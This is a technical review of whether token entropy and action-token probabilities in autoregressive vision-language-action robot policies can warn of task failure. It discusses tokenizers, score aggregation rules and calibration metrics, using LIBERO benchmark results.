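# Token entropy and predictive uncertainty as failure signals in autoregressive vision-language-action models

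## Action tokens, their probabilities, and what counts as predicting failure

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Engineers build one by taking a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on images and text, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Some VLAs produce a movement much as a language model produces a sentence, one discrete symbol, or action token, at a time. These models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the inputs and the tokens before it, and they assign each token a probability.

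Those probabilities matter because VLAs still fail often. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), a study of failure detection, reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks that a VLA has trained on and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. A robot with a reliable warning could stop, back up or ask a person for help. Researchers already use the probabilities a language model assigns to its words as a rough guide to whether its answer is right. A VLA already computes token probabilities when it chooses an action, so trying the same method on a robot takes almost no extra computation.

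### From an image to seven tokens

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is the standard example. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, built it from two image encoders, a small connecting network and the language model Llama 2. One control step runs as follows:

1. The camera supplies a single image. Each of the two encoders cuts it into 256 patches and turns every patch into a vector of numbers.
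2. The connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. They join the tokens of the instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", in one sequence.
3. The language model processes the sequence and outputs a raw number, or logit, $z_k$ for every candidate next token $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1: $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
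4. The policy picks the most probable token, appends it to the sequence and repeats step 3 until it has seven tokens.
5. The software converts the seven tokens back into numbers, and the arm moves. Then the camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again, about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

Six of the tokens set the change in position and rotation of the robot's hand, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper. A language model can only choose from a fixed list, whereas a movement can take any value, so Kim and colleagues divided the range of each dimension into 256 equal bins. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, because a few extreme movements would otherwise stretch every bin. The bins are fine. If nearly all sideways movements in a dataset lay within 2 cm of zero, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide, and a model that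 split its probability between two neighbouring bins would hardly be undecided about the motion. (Other autoregressive VLAs divide up the action differently, and pi0-FAST, for one, compresses a whole series of movements into a variable number of tokens.)

The probability of the full action is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(u_1,\dots,u_7 \mid o, \ell) = \prod_{d=1}^{7} p(u_d \mid u_1,\dots,u_{d-1}, o, \ell)$$

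Here $o$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $u_d$ the token for dimension $d$. The fourth token's probability is conditional on the first three, so it can be high even if they were poor choices. OpenVLA also uses only the current image, so a fumbled grasp five seconds into a task affects its probabilities at ten seconds only through what the camera can still see.

### The training objective

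OpenVLA learns by imitation from about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. For each recorded moment, training compares the model's probabilities with the tokens $u^*_d$ of the demonstrated action and lowers the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{d=1}^{7} \ln p(u^*_d \mid u^*_1,\dots,u^*_{d-1}, o, \ell)$$

Only action tokens enter the sum, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) also describes. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If demonstrators closed the gripper in 70% of the situations that look alike to the model, the best probability for "close" is 0.7. A token probability is therefore an estimate of what a demonstrator would do next. The loss has no term for whether the task succeeded. When Kim and colleagues adapted OpenVLA to the LIBERO simulator, described below, they replayed the 2,000 demonstrations and removed the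 307 that failed, so the model had no failures to learn from.

A model can imitate its training data accurately and still fail at the task. In the original BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot recordings, the first action of every demonstration was all zeros. A model that Kim and colleagues trained on the raw data often predicted all-zero actions and froze. RT-2-X, an earlier closed model trained on the same data, had the same fault. Its most probable action imitated the demonstrations but left the robot still, so the workaround was to execute its second most probable action.

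Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain why token probability might be linked to success. A policy tends to succeed in familiar situations, where it also tends to give its chosen tokens high probability. Low probability can point to an ambiguous scene, an unfamiliar one or trouble with perception, any of which makes a later failure more likely. The link is plausible, but nothing in the training guarantees it, and Zollo and Zemel treat it as a hypothesis to test.

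### Policies that expose no token probabilities

Most recent VLAs output actions as continuous numbers instead of tokens. A flow-matching or diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a chunk of consecutive actions. Physical Intelligence's pi0 takes ten passes. Different noise gives different actions, so there is still a distribution behind the output, but according to *CrossVLA* (2026), neither type of policy offers a closed-form log-probability for a chunk. Estimating the spread therefore requires drawing several samples and comparing them. The later pi0.5 first trains on action tokens and then gains a flow-matching module, which handles the control, according to the review *Physical AI* (2026).

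Autoregressive output is now the minority choice. Kadam and Parsa (2026) call flow matching "the current default in frontier systems" in their November survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Of the 15 main manipulation models they compare, ten use flow matching and three output binned tokens (RT-2, OpenVLA and ECoT), the newest from July 2024. Their selection omits token-based models such as pi0-FAST, UniVLA and MolmoAct, so the count somewhat overstates the shift.

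Speed and accuracy explain much of the move away from autoregressive action tokens. Kadam and Parsa report that a revised OpenVLA recipe, which replaced tokens with direct regression and made several other changes, raised average LIBERO success from 76.5% to 97.1% and ran 26 times faster. Discrete bins may not be the main handicap. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) cites LIBERO results of 81.2% for bins decoded one after another, 94.2% for bins decoded in parallel and 94.9% for a continuous diffusion output. Evidence about autoregressive token probabilities therefore concerns a design that developers of the strongest systems have mostly moved away from at the output stage.

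### LIBERO, the usual testbed

Most of that evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, but VLA researchers mostly use it as a plain test of skill. They report on four suites of ten tasks:

- LIBERO-Spatial: the same objects in different layouts, with the instruction identifying the right bowl by its location.
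- LIBERO-Object: a different object to pick up in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: a fixed scene with a different goal in each task.
- LIBERO-Long, or LIBERO-10: longer tasks that chain several actions, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it.

Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations for training and 50 fixed starting states for testing. The usual evaluation runs each starting state once, for 500 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) per suite. Some papers run fewer. *NS-VLA* (2026), for example, uses the first 20 starting states of each task.

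The simulator decides success by checking a set of conditions, such as whether the stove is on and the pot is on its cooking region. The rollout ends when all of them hold or the step limit runs out. The limit is 520 steps on LIBERO-Long, which is 26 seconds at the default control rate. On LIBERO-Spatial, *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) allows 220 steps and *ELMO* (2026) allows 280, so a slow rollout that counts as a failure under the first limit can succeed under the second.

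Failed rollouts run to the step limit while successful ones stop early, so a warning score that grows with the number of steps, such as a running sum, will separate the two without measuring anything about the policy.

Failures are also becoming rare. Reuss (2025), in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, describes LIBERO as basically solved and expects a good model to exceed 95% on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. In Zollo and Zemel's tests, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.2% of its LIBERO-10 rollouts, which leaves 234 failures. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, which leaves 14, so any estimate of how well a score detects them will be rough.

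### Measuring uncertainty and measuring a warning

Two quantities summarise the probabilities of one token. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible values:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Token entropy is 0 when one value has all the probability and reaches $\ln 256 \approx 5.55$ nats (units of the natural logarithm) when all 256 bins are equally likely. The negative log-probability of the selected token, $-\ln p_{\text{selected}}$, depends only on the probability the model gave that token, and it is low when that probability is high. Two distributions can therefore have the same negative log-probability but different entropies. If the selected token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the remaining 0.5 is instead spread evenly over 50 bins, the entropy is 2.65. The negative log-probability of the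 selected token is 0.69 in both cases.

A token score is a single number computed from these quantities and used to warn of failure. Other measures evaluate the score by comparing it with rollout outcomes. In the table, $y_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $c_i$ is the stated probability of success, and $s_i$ is a warning score that should be higher for failures. $F$ and $S$ are the sets of failed and successful rollouts, with sizes $n_F$ and $n_S$, and $N$ is the total number of rollouts.

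| Metric | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | $\frac{1}{n_F n_S}\sum_{i \in F}\sum_{j \in S}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$ | Ranking failures above successes, whatever the scale of the score |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{2}$(share of failures flagged + share of successes not flagged) | Catching failures and sparing successes, with equal weight, at one chosen threshold |
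| Expected calibration error (ECE) | $\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$ | Stated confidence that matches the success rate (lower is better) |
| Brier score | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$ | Probabilities close to the outcome, with a bounded penalty (lower is better) |
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\right]$ | The same, with an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes (lower is better) |

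AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is useful when failures are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 97.2% of UniVLA's LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. ECE is computed by grouping rollouts into bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ with the success rate $\text{acc}_m$ in each bin of $n_m$ rollouts. The NLL in the table is the negative log-probability of a rollout's outcome, not of a token.

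AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank failures above successes. ECE measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed success. A predictor can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts succeed. Predictor A reports a success probability of 0.80 for every rollout, so it is calibrated but can't distinguish failures from successes. Predictor B reports 0.99 for every rollout that will succeed and 0.98 for every one that will fail, so it ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident about the failures.

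| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Predictor B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm, because it doesn't distinguish one rollout from another. B is badly overconfident about the failures, yet a threshold at 0.985 catches all of them without a false alarm. A correction fitted on past rollouts can also fix B's calibration by mapping 0.98 to 0 and 0.99 to 1, but no such correction can make A useful as an alarm.

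The Brier score mixes the two properties, so it means little without comparing it with a constant guess. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of Zollo and Zemel's rollouts, and its token confidence had a Brier score of 0.150. Always predicting 0.828 would have given a slightly better score of 0.142. When Zollo and Zemel replaced each rollout's confidence with the average confidence for its model and suite, the Brier score generally changed little.

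### What a warning has to predict

The practical question is whether a low token probability or high entropy at one step predicts that the rollout will later fail. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, each rollout gets one label at the end, success or failure. At every step $t$, a detector computes a score $s_t$ from the rollout so far, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

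*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) studies when a robot should request help. For part of this work, an expert marked every step at which the robot's action did not contribute to the task. These step labels can conflict with a label for the whole rollout, because a robot may fumble, recover and finish the task. A score that spikes during the fumble is correct under the step labels but a false alarm under the rollout label.

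When the score is computed also matters. Zollo and Zemel mostly compute it before the robot's first movement, because an average over the whole rollout would include moments after something has already gone wrong. A score that rises only after a bottle has tipped over can still have a high AUROC if it is computed at the end of the rollout.

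## Turning the probabilities of one action into a single score

An alarm needs one number at each time step, but an autoregressive VLA produces a separate probability distribution for every action token. OpenVLA produces seven per step, UniVLA four and pi0-FAST a few dozen. The best way to combine these distributions depends on what the tokens stand for, which depends on the tokenizer, the procedure that converts movements into tokens and back.

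### What a token stands for

The simplest tokenizers give each dimension of the movement its own token. RT-2 uses min-max bins, dividing each dimension into 256 equal bins between the smallest and largest values in its training data. *OpenVLA* uses a percentile range that leaves out extreme movements, which changes the entropy. In the earlier example, nearly all sideways movements lay within 2 cm of zero and the percentile bins were 0.16 mm wide. One outlier of 10 cm in each direction would widen min-max bins to about 0.8 mm. A policy undecided over a 0.6 mm stretch would spread its probability over four percentile bins, but could put all of it in one min-max bin and have an entropy of zero.

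In both models, each action token belongs to one axis of the hand's movement or to the gripper. These tokens share a vocabulary with ordinary words. The Llama tokenizer had only 100 spare slots, so Kim and colleagues overwrote its 256 least used tokens. Entropy can therefore be computed over the whole vocabulary, as Karli and colleagues define it for pi0-FAST, or over the action tokens alone. The two versions agree as long as almost no probability falls on words.

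MolmoAct, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has 256 bins per dimension. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe one token per dimension in *MolmoAct*, but when they adapt the model to new tasks, including LIBERO, they train it to predict eight actions at once, or 56 tokens across seven dimensions. This is probably why Zollo and Zemel describe MolmoAct as producing several tokens per dimension. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities within each dimension and then across dimensions.

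Before it acts, MolmoAct also outputs 100 tokens that describe the depth of the scene, then up to five points that trace the hand's planned path. The action probabilities are conditional on both, so a score computed only from the action tokens leaves out any uncertainty about the depth or the path. MolmoAct could assign high probabilities to the movements along a badly planned path.

UniVLA's tokens do not each correspond to one axis of movement. In *Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of video frames about one second apart to compress the change between them into four codes, each from a codebook of 16. The language model predicts the four codes, and a small decoder combines them with features of the current image to produce a chunk of 12 actions. All four codes affect every movement, and the same codes can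 produce different movements in different scenes. The decoder is trained by regression and outputs no probabilities, so the token probabilities won't reflect its errors, such as misjudging a grasp by a centimetre.

FAST, the tokenizer behind pi0-FAST, compresses a chunk of actions in much the same way as JPEG compresses an image. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, describe these steps for a one-second chunk:

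1. Rescale each dimension so that its 1st and 99th percentiles become −1 and 1.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each dimension, which rewrites its curve over time as a sum of cosine waves. The low frequencies give the overall shape and the high ones the sharp jumps.
3. Multiply the coefficients by 10 and round them to whole numbers. Most become zero.
4. Write all the coefficients in one row, with the lowest frequency of every dimension first.
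5. Apply byte-pair encoding, a method from language models that replaces common runs of symbols with single tokens. The vocabulary has 1,024 entries.

The number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk. On BridgeData V2, where the robot takes five actions a second, FAST needs 20 tokens per chunk on average and plain binning needs 35. On a shirt-folding task where a two-armed robot takes 50 actions a second, FAST needs 53 and binning needs 700.

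Pertsch and colleagues developed FAST because binning works badly at high control rates, where consecutive actions are almost identical and a model can get a low loss by copying the previous token. In a toy experiment, they trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four points and raised the number of steps per curve from 25 to 800. With binned tokens, the model ended up repeating its first value. Copied tokens are easy to predict, so they can raise the average confidence of a binned chunk even when the movement is useless.

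A FAST token doesn't correspond to a single axis, because byte-pair encoding merges coefficients from different dimensions, or to a single moment, because each cosine wave spans the whole second. A high token probability also doesn't guarantee that the chunk will decode. According to *ActionCodec2* (2026), one missing or extra token gives the decoder the wrong number of coefficients, so standard decoding fails and the robot stays still for the whole chunk. Checking the number of coefficients catches this error, but averaging the token probabilities might not.

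| Model | What one token stands for | Tokens per prediction | Belongs to one axis? | Highest possible entropy per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | A bin on one dimension | 7 | Yes | 5.55 |
| MolmoAct on LIBERO | A bin on one dimension at one of eight steps | 56 | Yes | 5.55 |
| UniVLA | A learned code for about a second of change | 4 | No | 2.77 |
| pi0-FAST | A run of frequency coefficients | Varies | No | 6.93 |

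If the uncertainty is not tied to an axis, we cannot tell whether it concerns the gripper or the wrist, or convert it into millimetres. We also cannot correct or weight each dimension separately, which later sections discuss.

The newer tokenizer *OAT* (2026) orders its tokens from coarse to fine, so uncertainty about the first token affects the whole movement, while uncertainty about the last affects only a detail. A plain average weights both equally. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several more designs with learned codes, so tokens that don't correspond to a single axis are likely to become more common.

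### Rules for combining the tokens

Suppose a step has $m$ tokens. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the token the model selected at position $i$, $p_{i,k}$ the probability of candidate $k$ at that position, and $H_i$ the entropy there. The common rules are:

| Rule | Formula | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i$ | Confidence |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i p_i\right)^{1/m}$ | Confidence |
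| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | Confidence |
| Maximum | $\max_i p_i$ | Confidence |
| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i H_i$ | Uncertainty |
| Maximum entropy | $\max_i H_i$ | Uncertainty |
| Top-two margin | $1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (\text{highest } p_{i,k} - \text{second highest } p_{i,k})$ | Uncertainty |
| DeepGini | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \left(1 - \sum_k p_{i,k}^2\right)$ | Uncertainty |

The last two come from research on testing neural networks. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted them to action tokens in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. DeepGini is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give different tokens.

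Papers use "max" for opposite extremes of the token probabilities. In *SAFE*, "token max prob." is the largest value of $-\ln p_i$, which *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calls max negative log-likelihood. This value comes from the least probable token, so it corresponds to the minimum in the table. Zollo and Zemel's "max" is the largest probability.

The average of $-\ln p_i$ is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean, and perplexity, another common score for language models, is the exponential of that average. At any one time step, all three scores therefore rank actions identically and have the same AUROC, although their calibration can differ.

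The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means affects the ranking. For example, two actions might have seven tokens each. In action A, six tokens have probability 0.95 and one has 0.20. In action B, all seven have 0.80.

| Rule | Action A | Action B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.843 | 0.800 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.760 | 0.800 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
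| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |

Six high-probability tokens outweigh one low-probability token in the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean penalises the low-probability token more heavily. The right ranking depends on what that token controls, which none of these rules takes into account. If it controls the gripper just as the hand reaches a bottle, action A is probably riskier. If it controls rotation about the axis of a round can, its low probability may not matter.

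The minimum also gives more false warnings as the number of tokens grows. Suppose each token has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of getting a very low probability for some harmless reason. The chance that this happens to at least one token in a step is 19% with four tokens, 30% with seven and 76% with 28. The product of the probabilities has a similar fault with FAST, where the number of tokens varies. If every token has probability 0.9, the product is 0.12 for a chunk of 20 tokens and 0.04 for a chunk of 30. The geometric mean is 0.9 for both, so it's the better choice when lengths differ.

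### How the rules compare on LIBERO

Zollo and Zemel compared four of the rules on OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, another VLA whose tokens mix all the dimensions. They computed the scores before the first movement and averaged the results over four LIBERO suites of 500 rollouts each. Each cell in the table below gives the ECE and then the Brier score, and lower is better for both. The last column, calculated from their success rates, shows the result of reporting a confidence of 1.0 for every rollout, which makes both metrics equal to the failure rate.

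| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Maximum | Always 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.170 / 0.216 | 0.160 / 0.211 | 0.220 / 0.239 | 0.251 / 0.251 | 0.251 / 0.251 |
| MolmoAct | 0.116 / 0.137 | 0.113 / 0.136 | 0.083 / 0.128 | 0.147 / 0.147 | 0.147 / 0.147 |
| UniVLA | 0.123 / 0.069 | 0.144 / 0.078 | 0.336 / 0.192 | 0.049 / 0.046 | 0.044 / 0.044 |
| NORA | 0.140 / 0.142 | 0.162 / 0.150 | 0.442 / 0.354 | 0.148 / 0.148 | 0.148 / 0.148 |
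| Average | 0.137 / 0.141 | 0.145 / 0.144 | 0.270 / 0.228 | 0.148 / 0.148 | 0.147 / 0.147 |

The arithmetic mean is best on average, slightly ahead of the geometric mean, and Zollo and Zemel use it as their default. The best rule differs by model. The minimum is best for MolmoAct on all four of their measures, which also include NLL and a version of ECE that squares the errors. The geometric mean is best for OpenVLA on three of the four, and the maximum is best for UniVLA on every measure except NLL.

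The maximum's good result on UniVLA is weak evidence that it works as a warning. With any of these models, at least one token is nearly always close to certain, so the maximum is close to 1.0 for almost every rollout. Its scores match the last column to three decimals for OpenVLA, MolmoAct and NORA. It does well on UniVLA because UniVLA succeeded in 95.6% of its rollouts, which makes a constant forecast of success nearly right. NLL penalises confident mistakes without limit, and on UniVLA it is worse for the maximum (0.589) than for the arithmetic mean (0.276).

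ECE and the Brier score depend heavily on whether the overall level of confidence matches the success rate, and each rule shifts that level. For MolmoAct, the arithmetic mean appears to be too confident, so the minimum, which is lower, comes closer to the success rate. For UniVLA, the arithmetic mean isn't confident enough. Only 4.4% of its rollouts failed, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.044 of its ECE of 0.123, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Lower scores help MolmoAct and hurt UniVLA, so no rule can be best for both.

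Zollo and Zemel also point out that the dimensions differ in entropy, calibration and how much they matter at a given moment, and that a single improbable token may pose no real risk.

The differences between the rules also matter less than they appear to. A constant forecast equal to each suite's success rate would have Brier scores of 0.170 for OpenVLA, 0.122 for MolmoAct, 0.042 for UniVLA and 0.115 for NORA, which are better than those of every rule in the table. The comparison is a little unfair because the constant forecast uses success rates that aren't available to a raw token score. Still, the table is mostly evidence about the level of confidence, and a rule that does badly here could still rank failures above successes.

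### Entropy takes no account of distance

Token entropy depends on how the model divides probability among the bins, not on where those bins are. OpenVLA's sideways bins, for example, are 0.16 mm wide and cover 2 cm either way. If the model splits its probability equally among four adjacent bins, the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats, although the four movements lie within about 0.6 mm of each other. The entropy is lower, $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, if the model splits its probability equally between the two end bins, where one movement goes 2 cm left and the other 2 cm right.

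The other measures don't solve the problem. The table compares these two cases with the earlier example, in which one bin has probability 0.5 and 50 others share the rest, here with 25 on either side of it. The last column is the standard deviation of the movement.

| Distribution | Selected-token probability | Top-two margin score | DeepGini | Entropy (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
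| Two opposite ends | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 19.9 mm |
| Four adjacent bins | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.2 mm |
| One bin and 50 neighbours | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 2.65 | 1.6 mm |

Entropy and DeepGini are lowest for the left-or-right split, the only case where the robot might go somewhere completely different. The top-two margin is the same for this split as for the harmless four-bin case.

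The training loss treats the bins as unrelated categories too. *E0* (2025) acknowledges that cross-entropy over separate bins doesn't explicitly account for distance, but argues that this helps precision, because the loss penalises a near miss as a full error. A model can still learn the order of the bins from the data. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, the learned vectors of adjacent bins were much more alike than chance would predict. For 88% of bins in one type of policy and all bins in another, the most similar other bin was a direct neighbour. Lee and colleagues have MolmoAct start with some similarity between adjacent bins by assigning them to text symbols that share similar characters. If a policy has learned that neighbouring bins mean nearly the same thing, it can reasonably divide its probability among them, and entropy then includes uncertainty that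 barely affects the movement.

The standard deviation is easy to compute when each token is a bin on one axis. If bin $k$ is centred on the value $x_k$, the variance is $\sum_k p_k (x_k - \mu)^2$, where $\mu = \sum_k p_k x_k$. Position and rotation have different units, so the values need rescaling before being combined. A cruder method is to add up the probabilities of neighbouring bins before computing the entropy. Neither method works for UniVLA's codes or FAST's tokens, since their numbering doesn't correspond to positions along an axis. For those models, as for flow-matching policies, measuring the spread requires comparing several sampled outputs.

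### Entropies from different tokenizers are not comparable

A token's maximum entropy is twice as large for OpenVLA as for UniVLA, so an entropy of 2 nats is closer to the maximum for UniVLA. Dividing by the maximum puts both models' entropies on a scale from 0 to 1, but that isn't enough to make them comparable.

In *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) changed only the tokenizer, keeping the vocabulary and the number of tokens fixed. They compressed each chunk of 16 seven-dimensional actions, or 112 numbers, into 14 tokens with 256 possible values each. One tokenizer kept the two lowest cosine frequencies of each dimension. This is the first stage of FAST without the byte-pair encoding, so each token belongs to one dimension. The other used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of the 112 numbers that vary most in the data, so its tokens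 generally mix dimensions.

On demonstrations from LIBERO-Spatial, the average entropy at each token position was 5.919 bits with the cosine tokenizer and 6.665 bits with PCA, a gap of 0.75 bits (0.52 nats). These entropies measure how varied the tokens are across the demonstrations, not the entropy of a policy's predictions. The policy's loss was also higher with PCA, but by less. On one task, it was 3.419 nats per token with the cosine tokenizer and 3.513 with PCA.

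The robot's recorded movements were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the way each tokenizer encodes them. Both tokenizers have the same maximum entropy, so dividing by it wouldn't remove the gap. An alarm threshold chosen for one tokenizer therefore can't be reused for another.

Lower entropy also didn't reliably mean a better policy. Yang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model three times with each tokenizer and ran 50 rollouts on each of the nine training tasks. Average success was 86.2% with the cosine tokenizer and 83.2% with PCA, but the order reversed in one of the three training runs. Success ranged from 81.6% to 90.7% across the cosine runs, even though all three used the same tokenized demonstrations. On a tenth task, held out of training, all six policies failed every rollout.

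Yang and colleagues also measured how far the decoded movement shifts when a single token changes by a few values. A change of four shifted the movement about 28% further with a neural-network tokenizer than with the cosine or PCA tokenizer. Two policies with identical token probabilities could therefore be uncertain over different ranges of movement.

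## What high entropy can mean: several good actions, loose precision or ignorance

High token entropy means the model has spread its probability over several values. This can happen when nothing is wrong, because training teaches the policy to reproduce the variety in the demonstrations. If half the demonstrations passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the best prediction is 50% for each side. If they crossed open space at slightly different speeds, the best prediction covers several neighbouring bins. Entropy can also rise because the policy has reached a situation it never learned to handle. Only this last case points to incompetence, and entropy alone can't distinguish it from the other two.

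Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the data itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. A hundred more demonstrations at the obstacle would still split between left and right, but a hundred demonstrations with an unfamiliar cup would teach the policy how to grasp it.

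### Several good actions

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines demonstrations as multimodal when one observation leads to several well-separated sets of valid actions. This can happen because demonstrators have different styles, because several choices are equally good, or because the observation leaves out relevant facts. Missing facts matter for OpenVLA, which uses only the current image. If the task is to press a button twice, the image after the first press may look the same as the image after the second, although the right movement is different. The model's probabilities will then stay split between the two movements, however much data it trains on.

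Suppose the robot's hand has to get past a bottle, and the first of OpenVLA's seven tokens sets the sideways movement. The model gives left and right 50% each, so this token's entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. The direction determines the rest of the movement, so the other six tokens have entropies close to zero. The mean over the seven tokens is about $0.693 / 7 = 0.099$ nats.

The table compares this case with two others in which the uncertain tokens also have an entropy of 0.693.

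| Situation | Uncertain tokens | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Cause for concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bottle on the left or the right | 1 (sideways) | 0.099 | 0.693 | No |
| Crossing open space, with every movement token split between two adjacent bins | 6 (all but the gripper) | 0.594 | 0.693 | No |
| Holding an unfamiliar object, with the gripper token split between open and closed | 1 (gripper) | 0.099 | 0.693 | Yes |

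The mean is highest for the harmless movement through open space, and the maximum is the same in all three rows.

Because OpenVLA always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), a probability of 0.501 for left is enough to send the hand left. The model then computes the other six distributions given the left token and never computes them for the right. The entropy of the whole action is the first token's entropy plus the average of the later entropies over both routes. If every later token is certain on the left route, but on the right route the next token is split equally among four bins and the rest are certain, the entropy of the whole action is $0.693 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1.386 = 1.386$ nats. The token entropies along the generated left route add up to only 0.693 nats.

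The choice is also gone by the next control step. The camera now shows the hand to the left of the bottle, and the demonstrations continue left from there, so the first token's entropy falls to nearly zero. The high entropy at the point of choice may therefore last only one step, about a sixth of a second.

No published study appears to have trained an autoregressive VLA on demonstrations with a known set of valid routes and then measured its token entropy. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) comes closest. Chan and Kao steered pi0-FAST on a real robot arm by overwriting some of its action tokens with tokens for a chosen direction. They placed four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to pick up "the block" without saying which. The arm went to the intended block in 38% of trials when they overwrote only the first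 token, and in every trial when they overwrote the first two. So in pi0-FAST, unlike in the bottle example, the choice of route isn't confined to one token.

Chan and Kao then overwrote the first two tokens in 20 scenes of scattered blocks and recorded the entropy of the tokens that followed. Entropy was low at the third token, much higher at the fourth, and fell again later in the sequence. The low entropy at the third token fits the bottle example, since the direction was already fixed. The rise at the fourth doesn't fit it, but FAST's later tokens carry finer details of the movement, and the policy may have had several acceptable ways to fill them in. This evidence is indirect because Chan and Kao imposed the direction themselves and did not compare the entropies with how the demonstrators' actions varied.

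Multimodality may matter less on LIBERO. Datres and colleagues found little of it in standard simulation benchmarks, where policies that predict a single action remained competitive. *E0* reports some sign of it in 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations. For each of 10,000 states, it found 30 similar states in other demonstrations of the same task and sorted the actions that followed into two clusters. The average action lay 46% further from the nearest cluster in the most multimodal group of states than in the least multimodal group. But this method produces two clusters whether or not the actions are multimodal, and similar states aren't identical, so part of the separation may reflect different starting positions. If LIBERO does contain few states with several distinct good actions, a token score that works there could do worse on data from many demonstrators with different habits.

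### Loose precision

A hand on its way to a cup can travel a little faster or slower, or a centimetre higher, without affecting the result. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, used this tolerance to make robots work faster. They trained a policy on the original demonstrations, sampled many action chunks from it at every frame, and estimated the entropy from the spread of the samples. They assumed that people make varied, casual movements in free air and consistent ones when they pick something up, so high entropy should mark the parts that need little precision. They sped up those parts more than the rest and trained a new policy on the faster demonstrations.

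In a simulated insertion task, the original version of ACT, a policy that outputs chunks of continuous actions, succeeded in 21% of rollouts and took 452 steps. The version trained on faster demonstrations, with the high-entropy parts sped up most, succeeded in 30% and took 151 steps. If the high-entropy parts had needed careful control, this should have lowered its success rate. Doubling the original policy's speed throughout cut its success to 13%. The evidence comes from ACT and Diffusion Policy, neither of which outputs action tokens, but the explanation depends on how people demonstrate tasks, so it should also apply to token models trained on similar data.

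If entropy is normally high in free air and low at the grasp, an alarm with a fixed entropy threshold will tend to go off while the hand is travelling and stay silent when a mistake would matter most. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) defines a critical state as one where task success is highly sensitive to the action. In a non-critical state, the policy can recover from a wider range of actions. The same entropy is therefore more worrying in a critical state, but token probabilities don't identify which states are critical.

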